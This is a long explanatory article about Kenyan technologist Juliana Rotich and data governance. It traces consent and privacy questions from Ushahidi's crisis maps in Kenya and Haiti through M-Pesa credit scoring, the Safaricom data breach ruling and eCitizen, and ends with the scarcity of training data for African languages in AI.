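# Juliana Rotich on data governance, data sovereignty and inclusion in the AI era

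## Ushahidi and the handling of crisis reports, 2008 to 2015

Juliana Rotich (born 1977) is a Kenyan technologist and a co-founder of Ushahidi, a Nairobi non-profit whose free software gathers reports from the public and puts them on a map. She studied computer science at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, where she earned her degree. She told the South African site TechCentral in 2013 that she first set up routers for the American phone company Sprint, took a second job at a small data centre because Sprint paid too little, and then did coding and project management in Chicago. She went on to work as a database designer and data analyst. In 2007 she travelled to Tanzania on a TED fellowship and met Erik Hersman and Ory Okolloh. The three founded Ushahidi the next year with the developer David Kobia. Rotich was executive director from 2011 to 2015 and then moved to the board. She later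 worked on mobile money and advised the Gates Foundation on AI ethics. She has published little about AI, so anyone who wants to know her position on who should control African data must piece it together from her interviews, which are the only sources wholly in her own words, from texts she signed with others, and from the record of the organisations she worked for.

Data governance means the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, hold, use and share data, and who is responsible for misuse. Data sovereignty is the claim that a state or community should control data about its people, including data held abroad or by foreign firms. One way a government may pursue it is data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country, but keeping data in Nairobi does not protect people if the server is badly run. Informed consent is agreement to a stated use of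 one's data, given freely and with knowledge of that use. Ushahidi deals in crowdsourced data, which many members of the public send in, rather than data that a survey or an official body gathers. A deployment is one installation of the software, run by a particular group for a particular purpose.

### From text message to public map

After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, the government banned live broadcasting, and readers sent accounts of the violence to Okolloh's blog faster than she could handle them. On 3 January 2008 she asked Kenyan programmers for help. Okolloh recalls in *Ushahidi, or 'testimony'* that the Ushahidi site was live within a week, with 15 to 20 volunteers writing the code and no funding. According to Global Voices' *Kenya* (2008), a report consisted of what had happened, where, and who was involved, with a picture or video if the witness had one. A report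 could therefore name attackers and victims without their consent.

Suppose a witness in the Rift Valley sees houses burning that month and texts Ushahidi's number. The phone company carries the message, so it has her number. In the routing Okolloh describes, the text then goes to FrontlineSMS, free software for handling texts in bulk, which passes it to the Ushahidi platform. Administrators read it there and can write back, so they also have her number. She has agreed to tell Ushahidi what she saw, probably without thinking about the phone company.

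Rotich and Joshua Goldstein wrote a case study of the crisis for Harvard's Berkman Center, which Goldstein announced in In African Minute's *Mobile Phones, the Internet and Kenya's 2007-08 Presidential Election Crisis* (2008). They argued that phones and the internet had catalysed both mob violence and civic action. The crisis-mapping researcher Patrick Meier summarised the paper on his blog, in iRevolutions' *ISA 2009* (2009). According to his summary, they noted that companies and governments can trace people who send hate messages fairly easily. They also reported that, after the violence, somebody forwarded to the Kenyan government the contact details of more than 1,700 people who had allegedly promoted it. A phone network identifies a witness by the same means as a suspected inciter, so leaving a witness's name off the Ushahidi map hid her only from the map's readers.

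If the administrators cannot read a witness's language, someone must translate her message. Translators see the full text, including any names, injuries or phone numbers, and the witness does not know who the translators are. Someone must also read the place name and mark it on the map, because a text message carries no coordinates and the software requires a latitude and longitude for every report. The witness named her village so that help could find it, but someone else chooses how precisely the published map shows the location. In a small settlement, an exact dot with a date may point to one household.

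Then the staff check the report. In Kenya, Okolloh writes, they approved every item by hand and phoned or emailed the sender where they could. They compared anonymous reports with other sources, and posted credible but unconfirmed ones with a label. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone and Internet access helps – and hinders – accurate reporting in Kenya* names the blogger Daudi Were as the person who checked citizens' reports against government, aid-agency and press accounts. Checking conflicts with anonymity because the surest way to test a report is to phone the person who sent it, which requires someone to keep the sender's number.

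Nobody can undo publication, because anyone may copy the map. Any consent depends on what the witness understood when she sent her report. In Kenya, witnesses arguably understood a good deal, since Ushahidi had advertised itself as a public website for testimony. Okolloh acknowledged that the next deployment, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had no detailed guidelines for people making reports. She also pointed out that a group could run the rebuilt software privately and keep testimony off the public map to protect those who gave it. The group running each deployment decided whether to do so.

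### Rotich's account of the model

Rotich described the same division of labour in her fullest statement about Ushahidi, an interview in the journal *Field Actions Science Reports*. In the interview, *Ushahidi* (2017), she counted 90,000 deployments since 2007 and 6.5 million posts, or "testimonies", from 160 countries. She gave five reasons for the software's spread. It was simple, especially after a hosted cloud version cut deployment setup time from 30 minutes to three. It worked where connections were poor, and it ran on anything from a computer to a basic phone. Reports went through verification, which "depends on the organization deploying", with toolkits from Ushahidi as guidance. Finally, the organisation funded itself by combining grants with custom work for clients.

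The fourth reason matters most for data governance. Ushahidi wrote the software and offered advice, while each deploying group decided what to check and, by the same logic, what to publish and what to tell the people who sent reports. This arrangement is defensible because people in Nairobi could not have vetted reports from 160 countries, and a local group knows better which details will get someone hurt. But it also leaves nobody responsible for the system as a whole. The hosted version complicates responsibility further, because Ushahidi stores on its own servers data that other people collected under whatever terms they chose.

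While still director of Ushahidi, Rotich told Hazelina Yeo that technology was 10 per cent of what impact requires and that the rest was partnerships, engagement, community and expertise. She valued the data as lasting evidence, and gave TechCentral the example of a Louisiana group that had mapped pollution since the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Residents were building an archive and, "as a result, a body of evidence". Such an archive outlasts the emergency that prompted people to write. In the 2017 interview she also described CrisisNET, a project that was to combine Ushahidi deployments with thousands of other sources into one platform for the world's crisis data. A report of a flooded street sent to a local group would then have become part of a global dataset, a use that the group could hardly have explained in advance to the person who sent it.

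Rotich's totals work out at about 72 posts per deployment, but the number varied widely. Most deployments were set up as trials, for training or out of curiosity, while a few collected thousands of reports. Her statement that 450,000 people used the technology between 2007 and 2008 looks wrong. The Refugee Research Network's site carries what appears to be Ushahidi's own description of itself, which gives 45,000 users in Kenya, and MoMA, the New York museum, wrote in 2011 of "45,000 citizen journalists". Most likely, Rotich or a transcriber added a zero by mistake.

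Even the figure of 45,000 is hard to interpret. Okolloh, writing much closer to the events, says that "over 250 people" began using the site to share information. Perhaps 45,000 people visited the site and just over 250 contributed, though neither source defines its term. Rotich said in 2017 that Ushahidi could not count its users exactly because the platform had no log-in. The safest reading is that a few hundred people sent reports to a much larger readership during the Kenyan deployment, and "45,000 citizen journalists" is probably an overstatement.

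### Kenya: what the map added

A few hundred contributors could still have seen things that journalists missed. Meier and Kate Brodock tested this at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, and Meier reported the results in iRevolutions' *Crisis Mapping Kenya's Election Violence* (2008). The team coded reports of violent and peaceful events between 27 December 2007 and 27 January 2008 from mainstream newspapers, radio and television, from about a dozen bloggers, and from Ushahidi. They then plotted every event by date and place.

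Ushahidi's reports covered a wider area than the news media or the blogs, and documented many violent events that appeared in neither. They always included a specific location, unlike the others. Bloggers tended to report violence as soon as it started, well before the mainstream media. The mainstream media were the first to report death counts but often missed the incidents that led up to the deaths. Blog reports fell off after Ushahidi launched, which may mean that some witnesses switched to Ushahidi.

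These are good results for the model, with some reservations. Meier called them preliminary. Ushahidi existed for less than three weeks of the period studied, so the three sources were not compared over equal lengths of time. The score on location was perfect because the software requires a location. The foundation Humanity United supported the research and also paid to rebuild Ushahidi, and Meier later spoke for Ushahidi's Haiti map.

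The larger difficulty is that the comparison measured coverage and timing, but not whether the reports were true. Okolloh's team checked anonymous reports partly by looking for the same event in the press, and the study found that many of Ushahidi's events were not in the press. This check was therefore least able to confirm the reports that added the most. Okolloh argued that a large number of reports would correct errors. When someone falsely reported violence in the north-eastern town of Garissa, for example, several other people wrote within hours that the town was quiet. That kind of correction requires several people in the area who have phones and know about the site, so a single report from a remote settlement does not get it. Okolloh openly accepted this risk, writing that the site was never meant to reach the standard of a newspaper or a human rights organisation and that some information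 was better than none.

### Haiti: whose consent?

The Haiti earthquake of 12 January 2010 killed more than 230,000 people, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). Most of the country's mobile phone masts were working again soon afterwards. Within days a small group of Haitian and foreign volunteers had set up a free number, 4636, that anyone in Haiti could text for help. Few of the foreign responders read Haitian Creole, so the organisers of Mission 4636, as they called it, recruited about 2,000 Creole and French speakers online, most of them from the Haitian diaspora. A volunteer saw one message at a time in a web form, translated it, chose a category such as food shortage or medical emergency, and clicked on a map if the text named a place. Many volunteers knew the streets mentioned, and they could ask one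 another about unfamiliar ones in a chat room. The structured report then went to responders, chiefly the US military, through a feed that required an access key. Mission 4636 handled some 80,000 messages, typically in under five minutes each. Paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over from the volunteers.

Students in Boston, mostly from Tufts University, ran the Ushahidi map of Haiti as a separate operation, with Meier as their spokesman. From the second week they took translated messages from Mission 4636, refined the locations and published about 3,000 of them on the open web. They removed the sender's number from each record but left the text unchanged, including names and any phone numbers people had typed.

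Robert Munro, who coordinated Mission 4636, has been the harshest critic of that decision. In *The first full report about Mission 4636*, he states that most people in the initiative opposed a public map and that the map exposed the identities of people at risk. He advises anyone planning a similar effort to keep data private by default. He says that the organisers asked the Boston group to publish only categories and locations, since responders already had the full messages, and that the group declined. His most telling evidence comes from another researcher's interviews with fifteen people whose messages were on the map. All fifteen remembered 4636, but only two had heard of the Ushahidi map or knew that a map existed online.

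Munro goes further, citing a leaked document in which the US Department of Homeland Security listed the Haiti map among 50 websites it was following. He concludes that a foreign security agency recorded some senders as potential threats. As he describes it, the document shows that the department watched the site, which is troubling, but not that officials recorded any particular sender.

Meier replied angrily in iRevolutions' *Haiti* (2013). He wrote that two lawyers had advised that the senders had given implied consent, and that Munro had then agreed in writing to publication. Meier posted an image of the email. He said nobody from Mission 4636 had written to him to object, and Munro had not raised the objection in a study the two men wrote together months later. According to Meier, the students mapped only the most urgent messages, at a time when people might still have been alive under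 the rubble, and humanitarian colleagues judged the risk minimal. He said publication let the diaspora and aid organisations act on the messages, and that the US Marine Corps credited the map with saving hundreds of lives. Munro disputes such credit, and says that in at least one rescue the Marines thanked the Boston students for reports that two members of the diaspora had processed.

The email Meier posted counts against Munro's version of who agreed to what in January 2010. But a programmer who had worked on the translation system commented under the same post that he remembered people in a group chat worrying about making the data public. Both men also cite *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, 2011) in their support. Meier calls it the only professional and independent account, while Munro says the evaluators shared his concern about posting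 the texts. The evaluators had planned to work in Haiti as well as Boston, but according to Munro they never made the trip and so spoke to none of the people who had sent the messages.

The dispute between the organisers matters less than it seems, because neither of them could consent on a sender's behalf. Someone who texts a Haitian emergency number has plainly agreed to let rescuers read the message. But she can't give informed consent to worldwide publication without knowing about it, and thirteen of the fifteen people interviewed did not know. The better defence of the map is that lives were at stake and there was no time to ask. That justifies passing messages to anyone who could help, but it is a weaker defence for leaving names in the public text, since a volunteer could have removed them in a few seconds.

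Rotich is not known to have commented on the Haiti dispute. She was a co-founder at the time, and Okolloh was still in charge. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action* reports that Ushahidi afterwards helped to create the Standby Task Force, an independent body of trained volunteer mappers. In 2013, when Rotich was director, Ushahidi received $750,000 from the MacArthur Foundation to build a financial reserve and develop security measures to protect the platform's users.

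### People who never appear on the map

Better security helps people who report, but many people never do, some because they have no phone. In Haiti, 83 per cent of men and 67 per cent of women had a mobile phone, so a map made from text messages there was skewed towards men from the start.

Owning a phone was not enough to ensure that people reported, either. When Ushahidi tried to map the fighting in eastern Congo in late 2008, it received far fewer reports than expected despite wide press coverage. Okolloh's article gives several reasons. Power cuts kept people from charging their phones. Some could not afford credit, and others were fleeing and had no time to write. Many had already told journalists, charities and UN missions what was happening to them and had seen nothing change. They also feared reprisals. Ushahidi assured them that reports could be anonymous and general, but this seems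 not to have persuaded many.

Researchers at iHub, the Nairobi technology centre that Rotich also co-founded, later turned such lessons into questions for anyone planning a crowdsourcing project. Their *3Vs of Crowdsourcing* tells planners to ask whether the state filters or monitors the internet, whether it has a history of cracking down on online dissent, and whether people can post only anonymously, because the answers affect who will speak. In 2011, for example, Libyans joined a crisis map for the UN's humanitarian office on condition that it stayed private, and Munro reports that all of them left when the office made it public.

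Rotich mostly addressed exclusion through design. She said in 2017 that support for basic phones made Ushahidi available "to almost everyone". She told Yeo that tools of this kind could make city government more inclusive in areas "that may otherwise be marginalised", and in both interviews she pointed to Voice of Kibera, a deployment through which residents of a large Nairobi slum report on their own neighbourhood. Kibera is a fair example of what the design could do, since local people had a reason to keep reporting. Engineers can work on the problems of cheap phones and low bandwidth but not on fear of reprisal, so a blank area on a crisis map can mean either that the area is peaceful or that its residents are too afraid to report.

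### "A World That Counts"

In August 2014 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed an Independent Expert Advisory Group on what the UN called the data revolution, with Rotich as a member. The group's report, *A World That Counts* (2014), is a collective text, so no part of it can safely be attributed to her alone. The members warned that without prompt action, the gaps between rich and poor countries, and between people with and without information, would widen and the risk of human rights abuses would grow.

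IISD (2014) reported that at the report's launch on 6 November, the UN Independent Expert Advisory Group named two global challenges, "invisibility" and "inequality". Invisibility is the Congo problem on the scale of whole populations, where officials leave people out of their plans because no dataset records them. Global Government Forum's *A World That Counts* (2014) quoted the report's shortest statement of its aim, "No one should be invisible". The group also proposed global ethical, legal and statistical standards to improve data and protect people from abuse.

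The two aims can conflict, because counting people whom the state has overlooked means collecting more data about those who are least able to refuse and who sometimes have good reason to stay out of sight. Save the Children's sympathetic *Why should we care about data* (2014) summarised the group's position as openness by default, with privacy rights upheld. That default is sensible for a table of school enrolments but wrong for a text message from a named person in a ruined house, and Munro's advice after Haiti was the reverse. Much then depends on who classifies a given dataset, which would be settled by the standards that the group wanted others to write. Save the Children also regretted that the group had barely three months from appointment to publication, too little time for proper consultation.

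Rotich put her name to those recommendations while running Ushahidi. In the interviews with TechCentral, Yeo and *Field Actions Science Reports*, she talked about reach, evidence, verification and local partners. Privacy and consent did not come up in any of them.

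## Mobile money, eCitizen and control of personal records, 2013 to 2026

Reporting to Ushahidi was voluntary, and a Kenyan who distrusted the site lost nothing by staying silent. The companies Rotich worked for afterwards handled records that people create to get online or pay for groceries. In 2013 she and other Ushahidi co-founders started BRCK, a Nairobi company that makes battery-powered routers for places with unreliable electricity. By 2019, according to the German Africa Foundation's *Juliana Rotich (Kenya)*, BRCK had put free Wi-Fi in many Kenyan buses, bus stops and shops, and its roughly 2,000 hotspots served half a million users a month. Advertising paid for the connection. Any operator of such a network can log which device connected, where and when, and a passenger who objects has to do without the free Wi-Fi.

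Rotich won the German Africa Prize that year. In the German-African Business Association's *Technology can boost efficiency*, an interview about the award, she said that "technology alone is not the key to making progress", because people and organisations have to use it in a way that benefits society. One of her examples was Nigeria, where civic groups used Ushahidi to let voters report polling stations that opened late. Such a report helps only if an election official acts on it. She came closest to discussing trust when she said that institutions had to make people feel that the process was "responsive to their needs".

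Her acceptance speech in Berlin was about economics. Pelz (2019) reported in *Kenyan Juliana Rotich receives German Africa Prize* that she saw potential for a digital economy in places where nobody would expect one, and worried that African countries were creating jobs too slowly for their young people. Nothing in the interview or the reported speech concerns customer data or consent. She also recorded a video, "2101 as seen by Juliana Rotich", for an anniversary series by the French Development Agency. The agency's page for the series quotes eight other people but not her, so it does not show her views on data.

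### From expense cards to M-Pesa

In the 2019 interview Rotich said she was working on "start-up number four", a platform for small and medium-sized businesses. This may have become Boya, a Nairobi fintech firm that the Oxford Internet Institute says she co-founded and where she was head of strategic partnerships. *Boya*, the firm's entry in the directory of the American start-up investor Y Combinator, dates the firm to 2021 and lists two founders, neither of them Rotich. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because such directories may leave out a founder who did not take part in the investor's programme. Boya sells companies expense cards, which give an employer a record of where each member of staff spent the firm's money, and an employee can hardly opt out.

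In 2022 Rotich moved to Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, which runs the mobile money service M-Pesa. Customers use M-Pesa to hold and send money through a phone account. The Standard's *Juliana Rotich to head Safaricom's fintech integration unit* gives her title as Head of Fintech Integration Solutions, and Doha Forum's *Juliana Rotich* says she led the development of M-Pesa integrations for "strategic stakeholders". An integration connects another organisation's software to M-Pesa, so that a school, for example, can automatically match each payment to a pupil's fees. Payment records can also reach other organisations through these integrations.

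Rotich was still at Safaricom in September 2023, when Sakwa (2023) reported her appointment to advise the Gates Foundation on AI in *Safaricom's Juliana Rotich Joins Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Board*. *Juliana Rotich, Information Technologist and Entrepreneur, Kenya* (2025), a Princeton University lecture notice, describes her as a former member of Safaricom's board of directors. This is probably a mistake, since the other biographies describe her as running a department.

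### One payment and the records it leaves

Suppose a woman in Nairobi buys flour and cooking oil for 600 shillings and pays with M-Pesa. She enters the shop's till number, the amount and her PIN. Safaricom checks her balance, moves the money to the shop's account and records the transaction code, both accounts, the amount, the date and the time. It can link that record to the name and national identity number she used to register her SIM card.

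She gets a text message with the shop's name, the amount and her new balance. The shop sees that 600 shillings have arrived, and whatever part of her name and number Safaricom chooses to show. Neither can see the other's other transactions, while Safaricom can see both histories in full. Safaricom does not know that she bought flour, because only the shop has the itemised receipt, but the name of the business often reveals the purpose of a payment, as with a clinic or a betting company.

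If she asks for a loan from M-Shwari, a savings and loan service managed by the bank NCBA, it draws on mobile transaction data to score her, according to Gergogianni's *Safaricom in Kenya Digital Inclusion and Ways Forward*. Lenders keep their formulas secret, but the general method is well known. The lender calculates a few quantities from the histories of many past borrowers, such as how regularly money came in, how low the balance fell before payday, and whether earlier loans were repaid on time. It fits a statistical model that estimates the chance of default from those quantities, then enters the new applicant's figures. The result decides whether she gets a loan and how large it is. A year of payments shows roughly what she earns and when she runs short, though a single payment for flour makes almost no difference.

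This helps people such as a market trader with no payslip or land to pledge, who has little else to show a bank. But Gergogianni, a student at the University of Edinburgh, argues that M-Pesa has brought millions of Kenyans into the financial system while exposing them to high-interest loans with minimal consumer protection. Gergogianni also says that Safaricom controls over 80 per cent of Kenya's digital credit and that its access to transaction histories gives it a structural advantage over other lenders. If that share is roughly right, a borrower who dislikes how Safaricom uses her data has few alternatives.

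Records can also be linked to the wrong person. In *Wachira v Safaricom Company Limited* (2024), reported by Kenya Law, a man complained that somebody had registered a phone number under his identity card without permission, and that loans taken out through it had left him with a bad credit listing. The judge held that unauthorised lending through a registered number does not automatically make the phone company liable. In another case, reported by Nairobi Law Monthly, somebody stole a customer's phone and withdrew money from his M-Pesa account. Safaricom argued that it had blocked the SIM card on request and that NCBA was responsible for the loss. The High Court ruled that Safaricom had a duty to protect customers' account details from outsiders, and upheld an order to pay 452,868 shillings.

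How freely the woman in the shop consented depends on the record. She could have paid cash for the flour, and she can do without the loan if she doesn't want the lender to see her history. But she has to register her SIM card. The communications regulator told phone companies to update every subscriber's registration by April 2022 and later extended the deadline to 15 October. According to the blog Haki Pensheni (2023), Safaricom then suspended service to those who had not complied. Two of them, both advocates, sued for 12,000 shillings a day for each subscriber cut off. Safaricom replied that the registration was lawful and was meant to ensure that subscriber details were genuine and accurate. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but people are not freely consenting when they must register or lose their phone line, and with it their M-Pesa account.

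### What the Data Protection Act requires

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2019, consent is only one of several grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data. Others include carrying out a contract with the person, obeying a legal obligation and performing a public task. Safaricom can therefore rely on the contract to record the 600 shillings and on the law to register the SIM card, without asking for consent to either. Where a company does rely on consent, it must be freely given, which depends in particular on whether the company made the service conditional on data that the service did not need. A phone company that required customers to accept betting advertisements before they could send money would have trouble showing that they had consented freely.

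The second limit is purpose. CIPIT's *Austine Taabu Musungu & 10 others vs Safaricom PLC*, a case summary from a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, outlines the general rules. An organisation must process data for "specified, explicit, and legitimate purposes", keep it no longer than necessary, and tell people who receives it. Using a grocery payment record to settle a dispute with the shop plainly fits the purpose for which Safaricom collected it, but using it to decide on a loan is a new purpose, which the lender must explain and justify. The Act also gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by a computer alone, but it has exceptions for contracts and consent, and a phone lender can probably use one of them.

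A company's responsibility for personal data depends on whether it is a data controller, which decides why and how to process the data, or a data processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Safaricom is the controller of M-Pesa's payment records, and a firm it hired only to store backups would be a processor. A bank that uses the records to make its own lending decisions is also a controller, so a borrower may have to complain to two companies.

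To send personal data abroad, an organisation must either show the Data Commissioner, who enforces the Act, that there are proper safeguards or show that the transfer is necessary, for instance to carry out a contract. Sensitive data such as health records also needs the person's consent. The Act does not generally require data localisation, but the minister may order that certain kinds of processing take place on servers in Kenya. In a remark that Lionesses of Africa posted in 2017, Rotich saw "great opportunity" in connecting South Africa with Kenya, Egypt and Addis Ababa. Businesses trading over such links would send customer records across borders, but her remark was about connection in general, and she is not known to have commented on the transfer rules.

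### The sale of Safaricom customers' records

The best-documented dispute over Safaricom's customer data concerns events in 2018 and 2019, before Rotich joined the company, and nothing connects her with them. Eleven subscribers told the High Court that employees had copied data on customers' M-Pesa transactions, identities and betting behaviour and sold it to outsiders. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Court Kills 'Rogue Employee' Defence In Landmark Data Breach Ruling* (2026) reports that betting companies bought the data, and that a manager responsible for networks and M-Pesa systems had designed an algorithm to extract it. A betting company could use a list of people who already gamble, and how much they spend, to decide whom to target.

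Walter (2026), in *Judgement in data breach case against Safaricom set for May 13*, reported that Safaricom contested nearly all of the petition. The company called it an abuse of process because other civil and criminal cases over the same events were already under way. It said the eleven petitioners had not proved that their own data was taken, and that no admissible evidence showed that the alleged dataset of 11.5 million subscribers had ever existed. It also attacked a key witness, who faced criminal charges over the same breach, and argued that it could not be held responsible for former employees who had committed crimes for their own gain.

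On 13 May 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled against Safaricom. According to CIPIT's summary, the court found a systemic, large-scale breach and held that the constitutional right to privacy gives data controllers a duty they cannot delegate. The employees' crimes were therefore no defence, because Safaricom had a duty to run systems that would prevent them. The court also found violations of the rights to dignity and consumer protection, and held that distress, stigma and damage to reputation are enough for a claim without any financial loss. This matters particularly for betting records, because their exposure can harm a person's marriage or job without causing a direct financial loss.

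Each of the eleven petitioners won 900,000 shillings, or 9.9 million in total. Ngugi (2026), in *Safaricom Ordered to Pay KES 9.9 Million Over Customer Data Breach*, judged this too little to affect a company of Safaricom's size. The court refused to set up a compensation fund for the other subscribers. Amnesty Kenya pointed out that most of them will receive nothing and that many never knew about the breach. The size of the potential bill partly explains the court's caution. At 900,000 shillings each, Safaricom would owe 11.5 million people more than 10 trillion shillings, around $80 billion, which it could not pay. The court could establish a principle through eleven petitioners, but compensating everyone would require a much smaller standard award. A week after the judgment, Safaricom had not said whether it would appeal.

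### Who owns and runs eCitizen

Rotich's next post may have taken her from payments into government records. AAE Speakers' *Juliana Rotich*, a booking agency's profile last updated in 2025, calls her chief executive of Electronic Citizens Solutions, a Kenyan company in digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which other services run. Citizen Digital's *Inside eCitizen* gives a very similar name, Electronic Citizen Services (ECS), for the consortium behind Kenya's government portal, eCitizen. allAfrica's opinion article *Kenya Poised to Build a Robust Digital ID Ecosystem for Inclusive Growth* (2025) credits "ECS Africa" with supporting the portal and describes its writer as a board member of "eCitizen Solutions LLP".

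These are probably the same business, since the initials, country and line of work all match. The evidence for Rotich's post is weaker. The only source is a promotional profile that gives no dates, and Princeton's November 2025 biography of her does not mention the post. She most likely led ECS for some period after leaving Safaricom. She has made no known public statement about eCitizen, and the decisions described below should not be attributed to her.

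The state owns eCitizen, and a private consortium operates it. According to Citizen Digital, three companies built the platform and ran it until the government acquired it in 2023. Musau (2025) names them as Webmasters Kenya, Pesaflow and Olive Tree Media in *Inside multimillion-shilling agreements, the private companies behind eCitizen*. Belio Kipsang, the senior official for immigration and citizen services, told MPs that the Immigration Department had contracted the consortium to maintain the portal. The state also has its own head of eCitizen, Director General Isaac John Ochieng, profiled in the E-Governance Conference's *Ambassador Isaac John Ochieng* (2025).

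The consortium's money comes from users. David Kiprono, its director of government relations, told Citizen Digital that the treasury has never funded eCitizen and that a 50-shilling "convenience fee" on payments covers security licences, bandwidth and salaries. About a billion shillings a day pass through the platform. This arrangement saves the state money, but the people who keep the records secure depend on fees rather than on the department that owns the records. To replace the consortium, the government would have to find money and engineers who understand the system. Formally, the state is probably the data controller and ECS the processor, but that division works only if officials can check what the engineers do with the data.

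A report by the Auditor-General brought eCitizen before the parliamentary committee on internal security. In response, Kipsang announced plans for a disaster recovery site, a second installation that can take over if the first fails. Kenyans.co.ke's *PS Belio Kipsang Announces Plans to Establish Disaster Recovery Site for eCitizen* describes the site as a way to safeguard public funds. It is surprising that a portal handling a billion shillings a day apparently still needed one. Officials briefed Parliament on the audit again in March 2026. *eCitizen Grows to 22,000 Services as Kenya Briefs Parliament* (Onyeagoro, 2026) reports that they defended the platform's performance and promised continuous upgrades and a secure system. A recovery site protects people against lost records and outages, but it does not prevent misuse by staff, and it creates a second copy of the records that somebody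 has to guard.

Few Kenyans can avoid eCitizen. MIT GOV/LAB's *Market and People Solutions to Access and Accountability* (2023) counted over 5,000 services on it, and by 2026 there were more than 22,000. ID4Africa put active accounts at over 15 million in 2026, in a country of more than 50 million people. Those without an account or a computer can go to a government service centre or, as MIT GOV/LAB found, to a cybercafé whose staff act as go-betweens. A café worker who fills in a customer's passport form has to read the details, much as the volunteer translators in Haiti read the messages, so people with the least access to technology have to show their records to more strangers than other users do.

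### The proposal to sell state data

In June 2026 the information ministry wanted a new national council to gather data from across government and sell it through an online marketplace, according to Techweez's *Government Plans to Sell eCitizen and State Data to Generate Revenue* (2026). The marketplace would cost up to 396 million shillings and offer at least 1,000 datasets over five years, some free for public-interest uses and others at prices not yet set. They would include business registrations, passport applications by region, land transactions and crop production. The plan excludes names, phone numbers, identity numbers, email addresses and images.

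Those exclusions make the plan far less dangerous than the US trade in driver records that Techweez describes, in which states sell names and addresses. Still, removing names does not always make data anonymous. If a table shows one passport application from a small district in a given week, neighbours may know whose it was, and a buyer could link the table to another dataset. The usual remedy is to merge or withhold small counts before release. The ministry had not explained how it would prevent buyers from identifying people, and the ICT Authority did not answer Techweez's questions. Rotich has taken no known position on the proposal.

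The plan treats the data as a national asset, which is a claim about data sovereignty, and the ECS board member likewise calls in an opinion article for public-private partnerships to "ensure data sovereignty". One advantage of Kenyan control is that Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over whoever holds the data. But the employees who sold M-Pesa histories worked for a Kenyan company, so a rule that kept the records in Kenya would not have helped the victims.

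### Lessons from mobile money

Rotich has drawn lessons from M-Pesa about how inventions come about. In the 2019 interview, she credited Kenya's culture of entrepreneurship, its links with the rest of the world, and the arrival of fibre-optic cables at around the same time. The cables are the weakest explanation, because M-Pesa launched in 2007, before the first undersea cables reached Kenya in 2009, and it worked on basic phones without an internet connection. Rotich has not publicly drawn a lesson from M-Pesa about consent, credit scoring or the protection of customer records.

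In March 2026 Safaricom began to mask part of the phone number and shorten the names in messages about transfers between individuals, as Business Quest's *Safaricom Bets on Privacy as M-PESA Data Minimization Signals Shift* describes. This protects a customer from a stranger who might save her number after a payment, but it would not have stopped the employees who took data from Safaricom's internal systems in 2018 and 2019. To guard against such employees, a company needs to restrict who can search millions of accounts at once, log every such search, and have someone outside the team read the logs. Ngugi similarly concluded from the judgment that a company will struggle to defend itself if it cannot document who had access and how it monitored them. eCitizen needs the same controls, but the person who reads its logs would have to come from the state, because the consortium's own staff run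 the system.

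## African data and missing languages in AI, 2023 to 2026

Rotich's known public words on AI are two sentences from a LinkedIn post of September 2023, written after the Gates Foundation appointed her to advise it on the ethics of AI. As Sakwa quoted the post, she was "honored" to join the foundation's "AI and Ethics Board" and looked forward to serving with "a global team of experts in the AI space". CIO Africa's *Juliana Rotich Gets Role In Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* has the same two sentences in slightly stiffer English, probably because somebody edited them. Neither version mentions African data, consent or languages.

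In *The first principles guiding our work with AI*, the foundation's chief executive, Suzman, described an "ethics and equity advisory committee" of outside experts. It would advise on the design of programmes, help hold the foundation and its grantees to account, and suggest how to guard against bias. The committee is separate from the board that governs the foundation, though some headlines suggested otherwise. Suzman named no members, and no advice that Rotich gave as part of the committee is publicly known.

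Two of Suzman's principles are hard to combine. One is that anyone collecting sensitive data should first arrange informed consent, a way to opt out, and explanations in local languages. The other is that data should be shared "to the greatest extent possible as a public good". A farmer who lets a crop-advice service record her voice has agreed to one use, but releasing the recording openly would allow almost any use. Rotich has not said publicly how she would resolve this conflict.

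We can learn little about her opinions from her other AI roles. In 2019 she sat on a Kenyan government taskforce on AI and blockchain, a kind of shared digital record that is hard to alter. Bitange Ndemo, an academic and former head civil servant at the information ministry, chaired it. Korir (2019) reported that the taskforce recommended both technologies for fighting corruption, and blockchain for elections, but these were collective recommendations. According to the investor site Zonebourse, she joined the board of Atlas AI, an American company that analyses satellite images, in June 2021. On 20 November 2025 she lectured at Princeton University, but what she said is not publicly known. The university's biography of her listed a place on the advisory council of Microsoft's 4Afrika programme and did not mention AI.

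### How a language goes missing

Africa has about 2,000 languages, 75 of them with more than a million speakers each, according to a 2024 opinion piece by Lungati, Ushahidi's executive director. GSMA's *MWC25 Kigali* (2025) reports that less than 0.1 per cent of online resources are in African languages, compared with 53 per cent in English. This matters because AI models learn from training data, which can be text, speech, images or records. A language with little digital text or speech for training is called low-resource, even if it has tens of millions of speakers.

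A Yoruba-speaking farmer might ask a phone assistant where to buy a hoe, or *ọkọ́*. With different tones, the word means vehicle (*ọkọ̀*) or husband (*ọkọ*). A speech recogniser learns such distinctions from transcribed recordings. During training, a program compares the model's predicted text with the transcript and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct text more likely. Thousands of hours of recordings can cover old and young speakers, several dialects and noisy markets, while a few hours may cover only a handful of people reading aloud in a quiet room.

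The recogniser then passes its text to a language model, which can sometimes correct a mistake from context. But Yoruba speakers often leave out tone marks when they type, so the model needs a lot of Yoruba text to learn which word fits where. If it picks the wrong word, the farmer gets directions to a car dealer. She will probably switch to English if she speaks it, or ask a neighbour. The company then has few Yoruba users and little commercial reason to improve the service. It also collects fewer recordings and corrections from Yoruba speakers than from English speakers, so it has less new data for the next version.

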